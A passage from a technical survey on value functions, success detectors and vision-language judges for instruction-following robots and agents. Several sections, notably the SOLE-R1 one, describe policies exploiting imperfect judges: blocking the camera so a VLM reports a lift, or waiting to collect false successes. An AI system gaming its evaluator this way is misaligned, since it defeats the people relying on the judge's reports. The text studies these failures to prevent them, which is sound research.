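Tracking barely got worse, but the average reward fell by about a quarter in the original simulator and by almost a third in the second. Poses from a collection the model had not trained on were also harder to reach. If the first attempt at a pose or motion is poor, the user can search for a better $z$ in simulation without changing the networks.

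This is good evidence that a single learned policy can serve many goals on real hardware, but it does not show that the policy behaves optimally for every reward. The theorem no longer applies because the policy maximises $F \cdot z$ together with the terms for safety and human-like movement. The tasks also concern the robot's own body. The state does not include objects such as a cup or shelf, so no reward computed from it could express an instruction about them.

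### Objectives beyond a sum of rewards

Even an exact forward-backward model covers only Markov rewards, for which a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its occupancies. Bagatella and colleagues extend the approach to general utilities, which can be any differentiable function of the occupancies. Their counterexample for the ordinary model has one state and two actions, and the goal is to use both actions equally often. Any reward either favours one action or makes them equally good, and in the second case always choosing the first action is as good as mixing them. The model's family of policies may therefore contain none that mixes the two.

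Bagatella and colleagues' method, Soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness during training. The length of $z$ then controls how random the policy is, from uniformly random at length 0 to nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1. The researchers proved that, with exact training, this family of policies contains one as close as desired to the best Markov policy for any general utility. The proof doesn't provide a formula for that policy's $z$, so the agent has to search for it by scoring candidates with the learned occupancies.

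Such an objective can approximate a limit on risk, which no reward can express. The robot with a 5% limit on breakage can choose between a fast route with an 8% risk and a slow route with none. Its best policy is to take the fast route 62.5% of the time. An objective that falls steeply once the chance of breakage exceeds 5% would favour almost exactly this mixture. But occupancies don't record the order of events within an episode, so the state must still include the key for a goal like "fetch the key, then open the door".

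### From a sentence to a task vector

Forward-backward models accept rewards, states and motions as goals, so a sentence must first be converted into one of these. RL Zero, a method from 2024, uses a generative model to produce a video of the instruction being carried out. It then matches the frames to states that the agent has observed, and the forward-backward model supplies a policy that imitates those states. Nobody has to label the agent's experience with sentences, because the video model has already learned from other data how words correspond to images.

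Like a goal image, the imagined video shows only one way of carrying out the instruction, including incidental details. The order of events can also be lost, because BFM-Zero's training summarises a whole recorded motion by the average of its frames' backward vectors, which is the same if the motion runs backwards. Putting a cup on a shelf would give the same $z$ as taking it off. A sequence of task vectors, as in BFM-Zero's motion tracking, preserves the order, but then the policy follows the video step by step instead of finding its own way to the goal.

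The formula for $z_r$ is more direct. If a model can judge whether the cup is on the shelf in each of several thousand stored states, the average of $r(s_i)B(s_i)$ turns these judgements into a task vector, and the agent needs no further training. The agent also doesn't need a picture of one correct outcome, since every acceptable state contributes to the average. Grigsby and colleagues point out that needing a large set of states with known rewards is a practical weakness of these models, although a recent method can estimate $z$ from rewards that the agent collects as it acts. When the task is given as an instruction, any error in the judgements also affects $z$.

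## Judging whether an instruction has been carried out

When the goal is an instruction $\ell$, the reward in each Bellman backup comes from a success detector. The simplest detector takes one observation and the instruction, and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Some detectors also take earlier frames or the robot's actions, and some return a probability or a progress score instead of 0 or 1.

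If the observation shows the full state, the detector $D$ determines both the reward and the end of the episode:

$$Q^*(s,a,\ell) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[D(s',\ell) + \gamma\,\big(1 - D(s',\ell)\big) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a',\ell)\big]$$

This equation has a unique solution whether or not the detector is accurate. An agent that solves it has learned the best way to make the detector return 1.

### How a detector's errors enter the backup

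Suppose the instruction in the five-cell corridor is "go to the right-hand end", and the detector also accepts cell 1 because the two ends look alike. The values and best steps below use a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with a correct detector | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Best step | Right | Right | Right |
| Value when the detector also accepts cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
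| Best step | Left | Either | Right |

An agent in cell 2 now walks to the wrong end because the false success is closer than the real one, as is usually the case in long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a false success 10 steps away is worth 0.91 and a real one 200 steps away is worth 0.14.

A low error rate gives little protection, because the maximum in the Bellman equation selects the outcome with the highest score. If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of failed outcomes, and the agent can bring about 500 different failed outcomes, the chance that the detector accepts at least one is over 99%, assuming independent errors.

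Errors that occur at random, instead of always in the same states, are less dangerous if the detector looks only once, at the end of an episode. If it checks every step, the agent can simply wait. With a 1% chance of a false success at each step, standing still has the value

$$v = 0.01 + 0.99\,\gamma\,v = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99\,\gamma}$$

which is 0.50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent then prefers standing still to any real goal 70 or more steps away.

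Missed successes do less harm than false detections. If a detector looks once per episode and misses 36% of successes at random, every value shrinks to 64% of its correct size and the best actions stay the same. But the agent learns more slowly because it gets fewer rewards.

### Detectors learned from examples

Early systems for following instructions used a hand-written program to decide when the agent had succeeded. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) replaced this program with a learned detector. Its method, AGILE, trains the detector and a policy together in a grid world where the agent moves coloured blocks. The detector learns from positive examples that pair an instruction with a picture of a correct result, and from negative examples that pair the instruction the agent was following with a state it has just visited.

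This choice of negative examples works against exploitation. If the agent finds a state that the detector wrongly accepts, that state soon enters the training data as a failure. But the agent's real successes also enter the data as failures, and they make up a growing share of the data as the policy improves. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the detector's score and discard the highest-scoring ones. Discarding the top 75% worked best. When they discarded less, training began faster but later deteriorated.

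On 990 instructions for arranging blocks relative to each other, the agent reached 99.5% success, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. During the first 20 million steps, the detector's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, yet the agent learned faster than a standard agent trained on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that a lenient detector makes the task easier at first, then gradually harder as the detector becomes stricter. False positives can apparently be harmless if training keeps correcting them.

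The detector needed more than 100,000 examples for its best performance, and success was only 60% with 8,000. It also had trouble with cluttered scenes. In a harder task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes, and people judged 200 of its attempts. It succeeded in 92% of the scenes with four blocks but in 24% of those with eight.

A detector learns what an instruction asks for, so it may still work when a policy's way of carrying out the instruction no longer does. To test this, Bahdanau and colleagues made the red square blocks immovable. Success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the old detector, without updating the detector, raised success to 69%.

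In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) learned the reward from demonstrations of instructions such as "move the pan to the living room", carried out in simulated houses. They used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Each update computes the best policy for the current reward, then raises the reward where the demonstrators go more often than this policy and lowers it where they go less often. The table gives success rates in percent.

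| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that copies optimal actions | 20 | 9 |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 52 | 36 |
| Reward model trained on the true rewards | 74 | 66 |

The comparison gives the two reward models an advantage, because a planner with full knowledge of each new house worked out the best route for them, while the copied policy had to act at once. When an ordinary learning agent replaced the planner, the reward learned from demonstrations led to only 8% success in new houses. Much of this drop occurred because it is hard to find any reward by trial and error, since success with the model trained on true rewards also fell, to 9%. With extra guidance towards the goal, however, success rose to 58% with the model trained on true rewards, but only to 15% with the reward learned from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues think that small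 spurious variations in the learned reward mislead an agent that has not yet found the large reward at the goal.

They also found that in tasks that involved moving an object, the learned reward function often wrongly rewarded the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Demonstrators always put the object down within a few steps of arriving, so the demonstrations contain little evidence that arriving alone is not enough.

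### Describing what a failed attempt achieved

Hindsight experience replay turns a failure into a success at another goal, but when goals are sentences, someone has to describe the goal the agent reached. In *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a teacher does this. If the agent sets out for the armour and ends up at a blue torch, the teacher supplies "Go to the blue torch", and the agent stores the episode again as a success at that instruction. A second teacher names a goal the agent did not reach, as a negative example. When several descriptions fit, such as "reach the largest blue object", the agent can store another copy of the episode for each one.

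In a three-dimensional room with seven objects, the agent succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 8% for the same algorithm without a teacher. The teacher could stop after the first 1% of training with little loss in performance. This suggests that a person could provide enough descriptions, but this teacher was a program that read the game's internal state and never made a mistake.

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin et al., 2019) replaced the teacher with a learned describer. Every time the agent succeeds, the final view and the instruction form a correct pair of picture and caption. A network trained on these pairs then writes instructions for the failed episodes. The task was to fetch one of ten objects, each with a type, colour, shade and size. Ordinary Q-learning succeeded about 10% of the time, and relabelling by a perfect expert raised this to about 40%. The learned describer came close to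 the expert's result, even though its descriptions were right at most 78% of the time.

The team also tested how well relabelling tolerates errors by randomly swapping attributes in the expert's descriptions. When each attribute had a 50% chance of being swapped, only about 6% of descriptions had all four right, yet the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect descriptions. The agent can still learn something from a description with two correct attributes. The errors were also random, so there was no reliably mislabelled state for the agent to seek out. The environment also continued to give correct rewards for the agent's own attempts. The method's main restriction is that it needs successes before it can start. In this experiment, the team began using the describer only after 1,000 successes.

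IMAGINE, the agent in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), receives no rewards from its environment. It sets its own goals in a two-dimensional world of animals, plants and furniture, and a simulated partner describes what it has achieved at the end of each episode. These descriptions train a detector to judge whether a goal has been achieved. Each sentence the partner uses is a positive example for the final state, and every other sentence the agent knows is a negative one. This works if the partner mentions everything that is true of the final state. If the partner leaves out a true description, the detector is trained to reject a success.

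The detector then relabels a stored state by checking which known sentences fit it. It can also check sentences that nobody has said. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", the agent infers that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable, and turns "grasp green tree" into the new goal "grow green tree". The same rule produces "grow red lamp", which is impossible. The agent only wastes time on this goal if the detector always rejects it, but learns a meaningless behaviour if the detector accepts it by mistake.

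Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, combined the two lines of work for navigation in photographed buildings. They learned a reward from demonstrations and used an instruction generator to relabel trajectories. Their method outperformed several others by a large margin.

### Vision-language models as judges

All these detectors learned their vocabulary from one small environment. A pretrained VLM already connects words with images, so it might be able to judge whether an instruction has been carried out without any examples from the agent's world. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a sentence as the reward. TOPReward (2026) uses the probabilities that a VLM assigns to its output tokens instead of a written judgment. RoboReward (2026) trains a VLM on robot videos to give scores directly.

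Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, compared similarity scores with an explicit judgement in simulated homes. Each instruction had two parts, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed both. Their judge, ALVA, queries a VLM twice. In the first query, the VLM receives frames from the attempt and a list of the agent's actions, and summarises what changed between frames. In the second, it receives only that summary and the instruction, and scores the attempt from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete). The score becomes the reward at the end of the episode. For each reward, the table shows the highest success rate that policies reached during training, in percent, averaged over four types of room.

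| Source of reward | Success |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 75 |
| ALVA | 58 |
| RoboCLIP (similarity of whole video and sentence) | 29 |
| R3M (similarity of embeddings learned from video) | 24 |
| CLIP (similarity of last frame and sentence) | 3 |

The last frame is poor evidence of success for many of these instructions. If the agent has to put a cup in the sink, run the water and pick the cup up again, the final picture doesn't show whether the water ran. A judge that is given the whole attempt can tell, but its reward then depends on earlier steps. The value function therefore needs a record of those steps too, just as the agent in the corridor needed to remember the key.

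Kim and colleagues also tested the judge on about 500 recorded attempts per type of room. When ALVA gave the top score, it was right 99.5% of the time, and it gave that score to fewer than 1% of failures. It recognised only 64% of the real successes, often giving the others a 2. Without the list of actions, it recognised 38%. The VLM was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, so current models may miss fewer successes.

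These error rates come from attempts by policies that were not trained to satisfy this judge. The reported accuracy implies that only about a fifth of the recordings were failures, and when failures are more common, a larger share of the judge's rewards are false. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, and a judge accepts 64% of successes and 1% of failures, about three in five of the agent's rewards are false. The problem is worse for a forward-backward model that computes its task vector from judgements of stored states. If 10 states out of 10,000 satisfy the instruction, the same judge accepts about 6 of them and about 100 others, so the vector mostly represents the judge's mistakes.

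Kim and colleagues started each agent's policy training with human demonstrations, which made real successes easy to find. The results therefore show that a cautious judge can improve a policy that already has good examples. They show less about agents that start from random movements and have to discover what the judge accepts.

### Policies that exploit their judge

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOLE-R1*. Robots began with random actions and learned 40 manipulation tasks, most of them in simulation, without demonstrations, ground-truth rewards or a success signal. The only reward came from a VLM, based on footage from the robot's camera.

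SOLE-R1 receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous progress score. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then gives a new score between −100 and 100. Training required videos of failure as well as success, so the researchers inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and reversed short stretches of real ones, which made the robot appear to undo its work. They first used supervised training on explanations and scores, then reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

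Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. With models built to score robot videos without written reasoning, including TOPReward, robots had almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. In that group, robots passed 40% success on four tasks with RoboReward, Robometer and ReWiND.

The general-purpose models failed mostly because the robots learned behavior that the models mistakenly scored as progress. Schroeder and colleagues compared the progress each judge reported with the robot's actual progress. With GPT-5 and Gemini as judges, many policies had high reported progress but almost no real success. In some cases, the robot moved its gripper to block the camera's view of an object, and the judge reported that the object had been lifted. In others, the judge reported a grasp when the gripper was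 only close to an object. The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand, sorted the failures by main cause, and reported the results as percentages.

| Main error of the judge | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29 | 11 | 13 |
| Gave credit for a scene that resembled success | 15 | 18 | 20 |
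| Reported a success that had not happened | 9 | 42 | 38 |
| Other | 13 | 15 | 12 |

SOLE-R1 more often failed in the opposite way. Its scores stayed low and nearly flat while the robot hovered near an object or tapped a handle, so the robot had nothing to learn from. This failure is safer because the robot doesn't become skilled at the wrong behaviour, but it still doesn't complete the task.

The team removed parts of the judge's training to find out which ones prevented exploitation. Robots exploited the judge much more often when the team kept the reversed videos but left out the simulated failures. Reversed videos show a robot undoing completed work, but they don't show failures such as lining up with a handle and never pulling it. Removing the general training on spatial relations and on changes between images also increased exploitation. Removing the written explanations mainly made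 the scores flatter and noisier, which weakened the learning signal.

These tests support the remedies, but the basic problem remains. SOLE-R1 stayed fixed while policies trained against it, so they could keep searching for its remaining errors, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit those errors in unfamiliar situations. AGILE corrected such errors by continually retraining its detector on the agent's own states. It could do this because it had many examples of correct results for its instructions, which people who use a pretrained judge hope to avoid collecting.

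A progress score also changes what the value function measures, because SOLE-R1's score is a reward at every step rather than a single reward for finishing. If we rescale full progress to 1, remaining in a completed state forever has a value of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while remaining in a state scored 0.6 has a value of 60, so the robot should still finish the task. But if the judge gives 0.95 to a cup held just above the shelf, letting go raises the value only from 95 to 100, and a small risk of knocking the cup over is enough to make the robot hold on.

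### When people disagree about success

Whether an instruction has been carried out sometimes has no single correct answer. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed this even in their grid world, where it was unclear whether a block in the top right corner was "above" a block in the bottom left. They decided, by their own account arbitrarily, that "above" meant the cell immediately above. The 99.5% success rate measures agreement with that definition, so a user who understands the word more loosely would count some of the agent's failures as successes.

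Suppose 70% of people would accept the cup lying on its side on the shelf. A classifier trained on their answers learns to output a probability of about 0.7. If the system counts anything above 0.5 as a success, as AGILE does, the robot gets the full reward for the toppled cup and no more for setting it upright. The classifier then matches the majority judgment on every image but is still wrong about this cup for three in ten users.

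Using the probability itself as the reward preserves the disagreement, but the robot will trade it against speed. The yes or no answers behind that probability don't measure how many extra steps an upright cup is worth. At a discount factor of 0.9, an upright cup that takes three extra steps is worth 0.73, compared with 0.7 for the toppled one, so the robot takes the extra steps. If it takes four, the upright cup is worth 0.66 and the robot leaves the cup on its side.

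In other cases the speaker means something definite that the sentence doesn't convey. One of Fu and colleagues' houses had two beds, so "move the cup to the bed" had two possible destinations. If speakers mean each bed equally often, a detector trained on their judgements gives each bed a probability of 0.5. The robot then goes to the nearer bed and is wrong half the time, and more training data of the same kind won't help.

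The speaker knows which bed was meant, so the robot could ask. Fu and colleagues did not test this, but the Bellman equation can accommodate it. Suppose both beds are equally far away and a question takes one step. Asking first multiplies the value of guaranteed success by 0.9 because of the delay, while guessing multiplies it by 0.5 because the robot has an even chance of choosing the right bed. The robot should therefore ask. The answer then has to become part of the goal, for example by changing "the bed" to "the bed by the window", and the detector has to judge the new sentence.

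## Value functions for robots that follow instructions

A robot that follows instructions can use a learned value function to compare possible actions before it moves. The value function takes the camera images and the instruction $\ell$ as inputs, and a $Q$ function also takes a proposed action chunk.

Researchers train these functions either by Bellman backups or by regression to the recorded outcome, such as the Monte Carlo return or the number of seconds until the robot finished.

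Google's SayCan (2022) used backups to learn value functions for short skills, such as "pick up the sponge". A language model scored how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a value function estimated the chance that the skill would succeed in the current scene. The robot chose the skill with the highest product of the two scores. Q-Transformer (2023) used backups on recorded data to train one large network for many instructions. Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEEQ* that Q-Transformer learned from scratch, without a pretrained VLM's knowledge of images and language. Newer value functions start from a VLM. The policies they improve are usually vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are VLMs trained further to output robot actions.

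### What each target measures

Suppose that in half of the recordings that pass through scene A, the operator puts the red cup on the shelf in 4 seconds. In the other half, the operator first sets the cup down to change grip and takes 12 seconds. From scene B, the task takes 6 seconds in every recording. The table shows the number of seconds left according to each kind of target.

| Training target | Scene A | Scene B |
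|---|---|---|
| Regression to the recorded time | 8 | 6 |
| Backup through the recorded next action | 8 | 6 |
| Backup through the best next action | 4 | 6 |

Regression learns the average, so it ranks scene B first. A robot that can choose its actions should prefer scene A, because it can skip the change of grip. A backup ranks scene A first only if it uses the best next action. A backup that uses the recorded next action, called SARSA, gives the same ranking as regression. If the long recordings were due to chance, such as a cup that slips half the time whatever the robot does, 8 seconds is the correct answer and all three methods give it.

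The difference here therefore comes from the maximum over actions, which is convenient to take in a backup. The drawback is that errors build up over long chains of backups, as they did with target-state goals.

### Regression followed by more practice

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses regression in its method RECAP. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and on the recorded returns of the robot's attempts, each labelled as a success or failure. Given an image and an instruction, the network assigns a probability to each of 201 ranges of value. The average of this distribution is a scaled estimate of the number of steps left until success.

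RECAP then uses the values to judge recorded actions. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next $N$ steps plus the change in value:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N},\ell) - V(o_t,\ell)$$

For example, if the estimated time to finish falls from 30 seconds to 27 in one second, the action was 2 seconds better than expected, because the estimate should have fallen by only one second. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, with an extra input that marks which ones were better than expected. At run time, the robot sets this input to "better".

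The robot then makes new attempts, and both networks train again. Each round improves on the behaviour in the latest data, so repeated practice partly replaces the maximum in the backup. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Amin and colleagues describe their value estimator as less optimal than an off-policy Q-function, but simple and highly reliable.

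Search is another way to improve on the recorded behaviour. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to predict Monte Carlo returns and used it to guide a search through simulated futures. With 10 minutes of search per episode, the learned values made no difference to the success rate, which was 87.4%. With 30 minutes, success was 91.6% with them and 88.4% without, a difference of 16 successes in 500 episodes. Near the start of a search, every branch was still far from the goal, so discounting made all the values small and nearly equal. Fitting the returns by regression avoids the errors of a long chain of backups, but not this effect of discounting.

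### SeeQ: backups within one subtask

SeeQ keeps the backups but applies them to a shorter task. It relies on recordings divided into annotated subtasks, such as grasping a hanger or putting it into one sleeve of a shirt. Its Q-function estimates how well an action chunk serves the current subtask, not the whole instruction. The reward is 1 when the subtask ends and 0 before.

If $u_t$ is the subtask at time $t$ and a chunk has $H$ steps, the training target is

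$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j r_{u_t}(s_{t+j}) + \gamma^H (1-I_t)\,\max_{i \le 8}\, \bar Q\big(s_{t+H},\, a^{(i)},\, \ell,\, u_{t+H}\big)$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of the network, and $I_t$ is 1 if the subtask ends during the chunk and 0 otherwise. The eight candidates $a^{(i)}$ are action chunks that the robot's existing policy proposes for the next state. A maximum over all possible chunks would be impossible to compute, and using these candidates limits it to movements the robot might plausibly make.

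The factor $1-I_t$ stops the backup at the end of a subtask. Suppose the discount over one chunk is 0.9 and the hanger will be in the sleeve after three more chunks. If we ignore discounting within a chunk, the targets for the three chunks are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. When the next subtask begins, the value drops to reflect how much of that subtask is left. Whether the next subtask looks easy or hard does not affect the three earlier targets.

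A chunk lasts one second. The test tasks take one to three minutes, but their subtasks last about 5 to 25 seconds on average, so this shortens the chain through which information about success has to pass from 60–180 backups to about 5–25.

The subtask resembles the state of a reward machine, but a reward machine's backups continue from one state to the next, so the value of an early step includes its effects on later ones. SeeQ's values leave out these effects. Singh and colleagues mention a robot that knocks over one object while packing another. The accident makes later subtasks harder but doesn't lower the value of the current one.

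### Naming the subtask before valuing it

The annotations are not available when the robot is working, so the network has to infer the current subtask, and it first writes a short description of it. It then estimates the value from this description, the images, the instruction and the candidate chunk. The network learns to write the descriptions by ordinary next-word prediction on the annotations, at the same time as it learns the values.

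To steer the robot, the existing policy proposes eight chunks, and SeeQ selects the one with the highest value. The robot chooses a new chunk every half second and updates the subtask description every two seconds.

Singh and colleagues built their value function from PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, by training it on about 40,000 recordings of 131 tasks for two-armed robots. They then finetuned a separate copy for each of four test tasks, using 97 to 473 recordings per task. The policy that proposed the chunks, a VLA called π0.5, was also finetuned on each task. The table shows the number of successes in 24 trials.

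| Task | Policy alone | With SeeQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a shirt | 10 | 22 |
| Seal a container with four flaps | 10 | 15 |
| Pack groceries into boxes | 9 | 17 |
| Take apart LEGO blocks and sort them by colour | 5 | 10 |

Both systems were given the same physical set-up and instruction in each trial. Overall success rose from 35% to 67%. A gain of five successes in 24 trials, as in the container and LEGO tasks, could be due to chance, but a gain of 12 almost certainly isn't. In the grocery and LEGO tasks, the policy also received the current subtask as a prompt, and a person switched the prompt to the next subtask by hand. SeeQ inferred the subtask for its own estimates, but the complete system still needed someone to follow the robot's progress.

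### Which part of SeeQ helped

On two of the tasks, Singh and colleagues compared SeeQ with other ways of training the same VLM on the same recordings. The figures are again successes out of 24 trials.

| Value function | Shirt | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 10 | 9 |
| Whole task, Monte Carlo regression | 9 | 10 |
| Whole task, backups through the best of eight candidates | 12 | 9 |
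| Subtask, SARSA | 13 | 10 |
| SeeQ | 22 | 17 |

Whole-task values barely helped, whichever training target they used. During training, the values from whole-task backups were persistently below the recorded returns. In one recording that Singh and colleagues plotted, these values were almost uninformative until near the end. The Monte Carlo values were noisy.

The last two rows differ only in the action the backup uses. SARSA uses the recorded chunk, while SeeQ uses the best of eight candidates. Across both tasks, this change raised successes from 23 to 39 in 48 trials, the clearest evidence in the comparison for the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation.

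The shorter horizon did not help on its own. In the shirt task, backups within subtasks gave 8 successes, fewer than the policy achieved alone, when the network neither predicted the subtask nor used it to estimate the value. Training the network to predict the subtask as well raised the number to 15, and using the predicted text in the value estimate raised it to 22. The figure of 15 is slightly inflated because the team chose the better of two saved versions of that network.

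The text probably helps because similar images can belong to different subtasks. A hanger next to a sleeve may be about to go in or may have just come out. Without the text, the network's values fell gradually around a change of subtask, over 4 to 24 frames in the paper's examples. With the text, most of the drop came in the single frame where the predicted subtask changed. A wrong prediction would make the text harmful, because the network would score every candidate for the wrong subtask.

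Pretraining on many robot tasks was just as important. When the team finetuned PaliGemma directly on the shirt recordings, the robot succeeded 8 times. With a much smaller network that also had no robot pretraining, it succeeded 16 times. Without this pretraining, the large network's values were more sensitive to small changes in the images, which suggests that it had memorised incidental visual details. All these tests used one garment task, so the size of each contribution may differ on other tasks.

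### RynnValue: seconds left until completion

RynnValue, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, uses regression on a much larger scale. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, train a VLM to predict the temporal distance to the completion of an instruction. For an image at time $t$ in a recording that completes its goal at time $t_G$, the target is

$$v^*_t = \max(0,\ t_G - t)$$

An image taken 12 seconds into a 20-second recording has a target of 8 seconds. The network also predicts the time between pairs of images, which is negative if the second image was recorded before the first.

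These labels take little work to produce because recordings already have timestamps. The team only had to identify when each goal was complete, by using existing subtask annotations or trimming the end of the recording. They got about 3 million clips with instructions from over 7,000 hours of robot, simulation and human data. SeeQ needs subtask annotations and a policy that can propose alternative actions for each backup, while RynnValue can learn from any successful recording with an instruction.

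A network that always receives eight evenly spaced images in order can predict the remaining time from an image's position in the list, without using what the image shows. Huang and colleagues therefore chose images at irregular times and shuffled many of the sequences. They also prevented the estimate for one image from using the estimates for the others.

They tested RynnValue on 976 recordings from six unfamiliar sets of robots and scenes. The model had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Its rankings were scored by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RynnValue scored 0.704, and Robometer, the best earlier model, scored 0.655. If there are no ties, RynnValue put about 85% of pairs in the right order and Robometer about 83%. RynnValue did better on four of the six sets and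 worse on two. Its score fell to 0.159 without shuffling and to 0.207 with evenly spaced images, so removing either precaution against counting changed the score far more than switching between the two models did.

### Why the countdown follows the recorded behaviour

RynnValue is trained to predict the time that the recorded operator or robot took. In scene A of the earlier example, the recordings took 4 or 12 seconds, so the model's estimate would be 8. More recordings of the same kind would make this average more accurate, but they would not move it towards 4. If a skilled operator always slows down near a glass, the model learns that scenes near a glass are far from completion, even if a robot with a steadier grip could move faster.

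Huang and colleagues state that their targets assume the aim is roughly to finish in minimum time. If every recording were as fast as possible, the countdown would equal the optimal number of seconds left, and regression and backups would give the same values. But demonstrations by people operating a robot remotely often include pauses and corrections. Some instructions also require something other than speed, such as "carry the full cup without spilling", for which the quickest recording may not be the best.

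A second limitation is that RynnValue is a $V$ function with no action input, so it can't compare two action chunks that start from the same image. To steer a robot, the team used a model that generated four candidate chunks and a predicted video of each result. RynnValue then chose the chunk that appeared to make the most progress. Across two tasks with 20 trials each, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials alone, 29 with Robometer's choices and 32 with RynnValue's. The method's success depends on the predicted video as well as the value.

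### Using the countdown as a reward

In most of the robot experiments, RynnValue supplied a denser reward for a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. With the potential $\Phi_t = -v_t$, the reward was

$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,\big(\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big)$$

where $r_t$ was −1 until a person confirmed success and 0 on the successful step. If the countdown falls from 20 to 18 seconds and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the added term is about $2\kappa$. If the robot undoes its work and the countdown returns to 20, the term is about $-2\kappa$. This form of bonus is called potential-based shaping. The robot can't collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth, which makes it safer than paying a progress score at every step.

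The team tested four tasks, including serving a steak with a spatula and putting a box in a drawer. None of them appeared in RynnValue's training data. The table gives the average success rate in percent over 80 trials, 20 for each task.

| Reward | Learning from recordings | Learning by further practice |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| With Robometer's progress | 63.8 | 52.5 |
| With RynnValue's countdown | 82.5 | 72.5 |

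A policy that imitated the successful recordings reached 23.8%. The two columns are not directly comparable because the practice runs started from different policies and three of their four tests varied the objects' positions.

The algorithm in the middle column was implicit Q-learning, which uses Bellman backups. With the success reward alone, it did no better than imitation. Adding the countdown provided useful information at every step, so that information did not have to travel back from the end of the task. These gains therefore show that values learned by regression can make another learner's backups much more effective, not that regression can replace backups.

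RynnValue also helped filter demonstrations, though less reliably. Removing low-scoring segments raised an imitation policy's average success rate from 35% to 42.5%, but its success rate on the drawer task fell from 40% to 0%. The model's input came only from external cameras, which may not show whether the box is firmly in the gripper.

### Progress scores and comparisons

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also learns from recorded behaviour, but its main target is progress instead of time left. For frame $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames, the target is $t/T$. This rises from near 0 to 1 in every such recording, so tasks of different lengths share a scale.

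Progress in this sense isn't quite a value, because it depends on the past. Suppose two recordings reach the same scene 5 seconds before they finish. If the first took 10 seconds in total and the second took 20, the scene's progress is 0.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second. A value function should give the scene the same value in both, since the same work remains.

Failed attempts are also difficult to use, because nobody knows how much progress each frame represents. Robometer takes an instruction and two videos and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. Some pairs contain a success and a failure, some include a video of a different task, and some contain a success and a copy of it with part running backwards. These comparisons don't require scores for individual frames, so the model can use the failures among more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

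A version trained on progress alone scored 0.292 on the benchmark where the full model scored 0.655, so the comparisons account for much of Robometer's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. They show which recorded behaviour is better, but they don't compute what the robot could achieve by combining the best parts of several recordings.

### Values from examples in the input

A value model can also adapt to a new task without further training if its input contains an example. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) describes GVL, which prompts a pretrained VLM to estimate progress from a video of the task. Without training on robots, it made useful predictions for more than 300 real tasks, and it could also use examples from other tasks or videos of people. But it scored only 0.199 on the benchmark that Robometer and RynnValue used, so the general VLM estimated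 progress much less reliably than the specialised models.

In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide ten demonstrations of each new task. A trained value model compares the current scene with the shortest demonstration and estimates how far the robot has progressed through the task. The robot then finds the demonstrated action chunk whose progress is closest to this estimate, and a modified π0.5 policy uses the chunk as an example for the robot's next movement.

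The team tested eight tasks that neither network had trained on, with ten trials each. Ordinary π0.5 succeeded in 5 of the 80 trials (6.2%). Choosing examples that looked similar raised this to 12 (15%), and choosing them by progress raised it to 19 (23.8%). Appearance can be misleading when a robot passes through similar scenes at different stages, such as before and after it wipes a plate.

On the new tasks, the model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.52 with people's judgements of progress, compared with 0.38 for a version without a demonstration and 0.43 for a RECAP-style value function. VICTR learns its progress scores by regression on labels that another model produced after seeing how each recording ended. It uses these scores to find a suitable example and does not rank possible actions.

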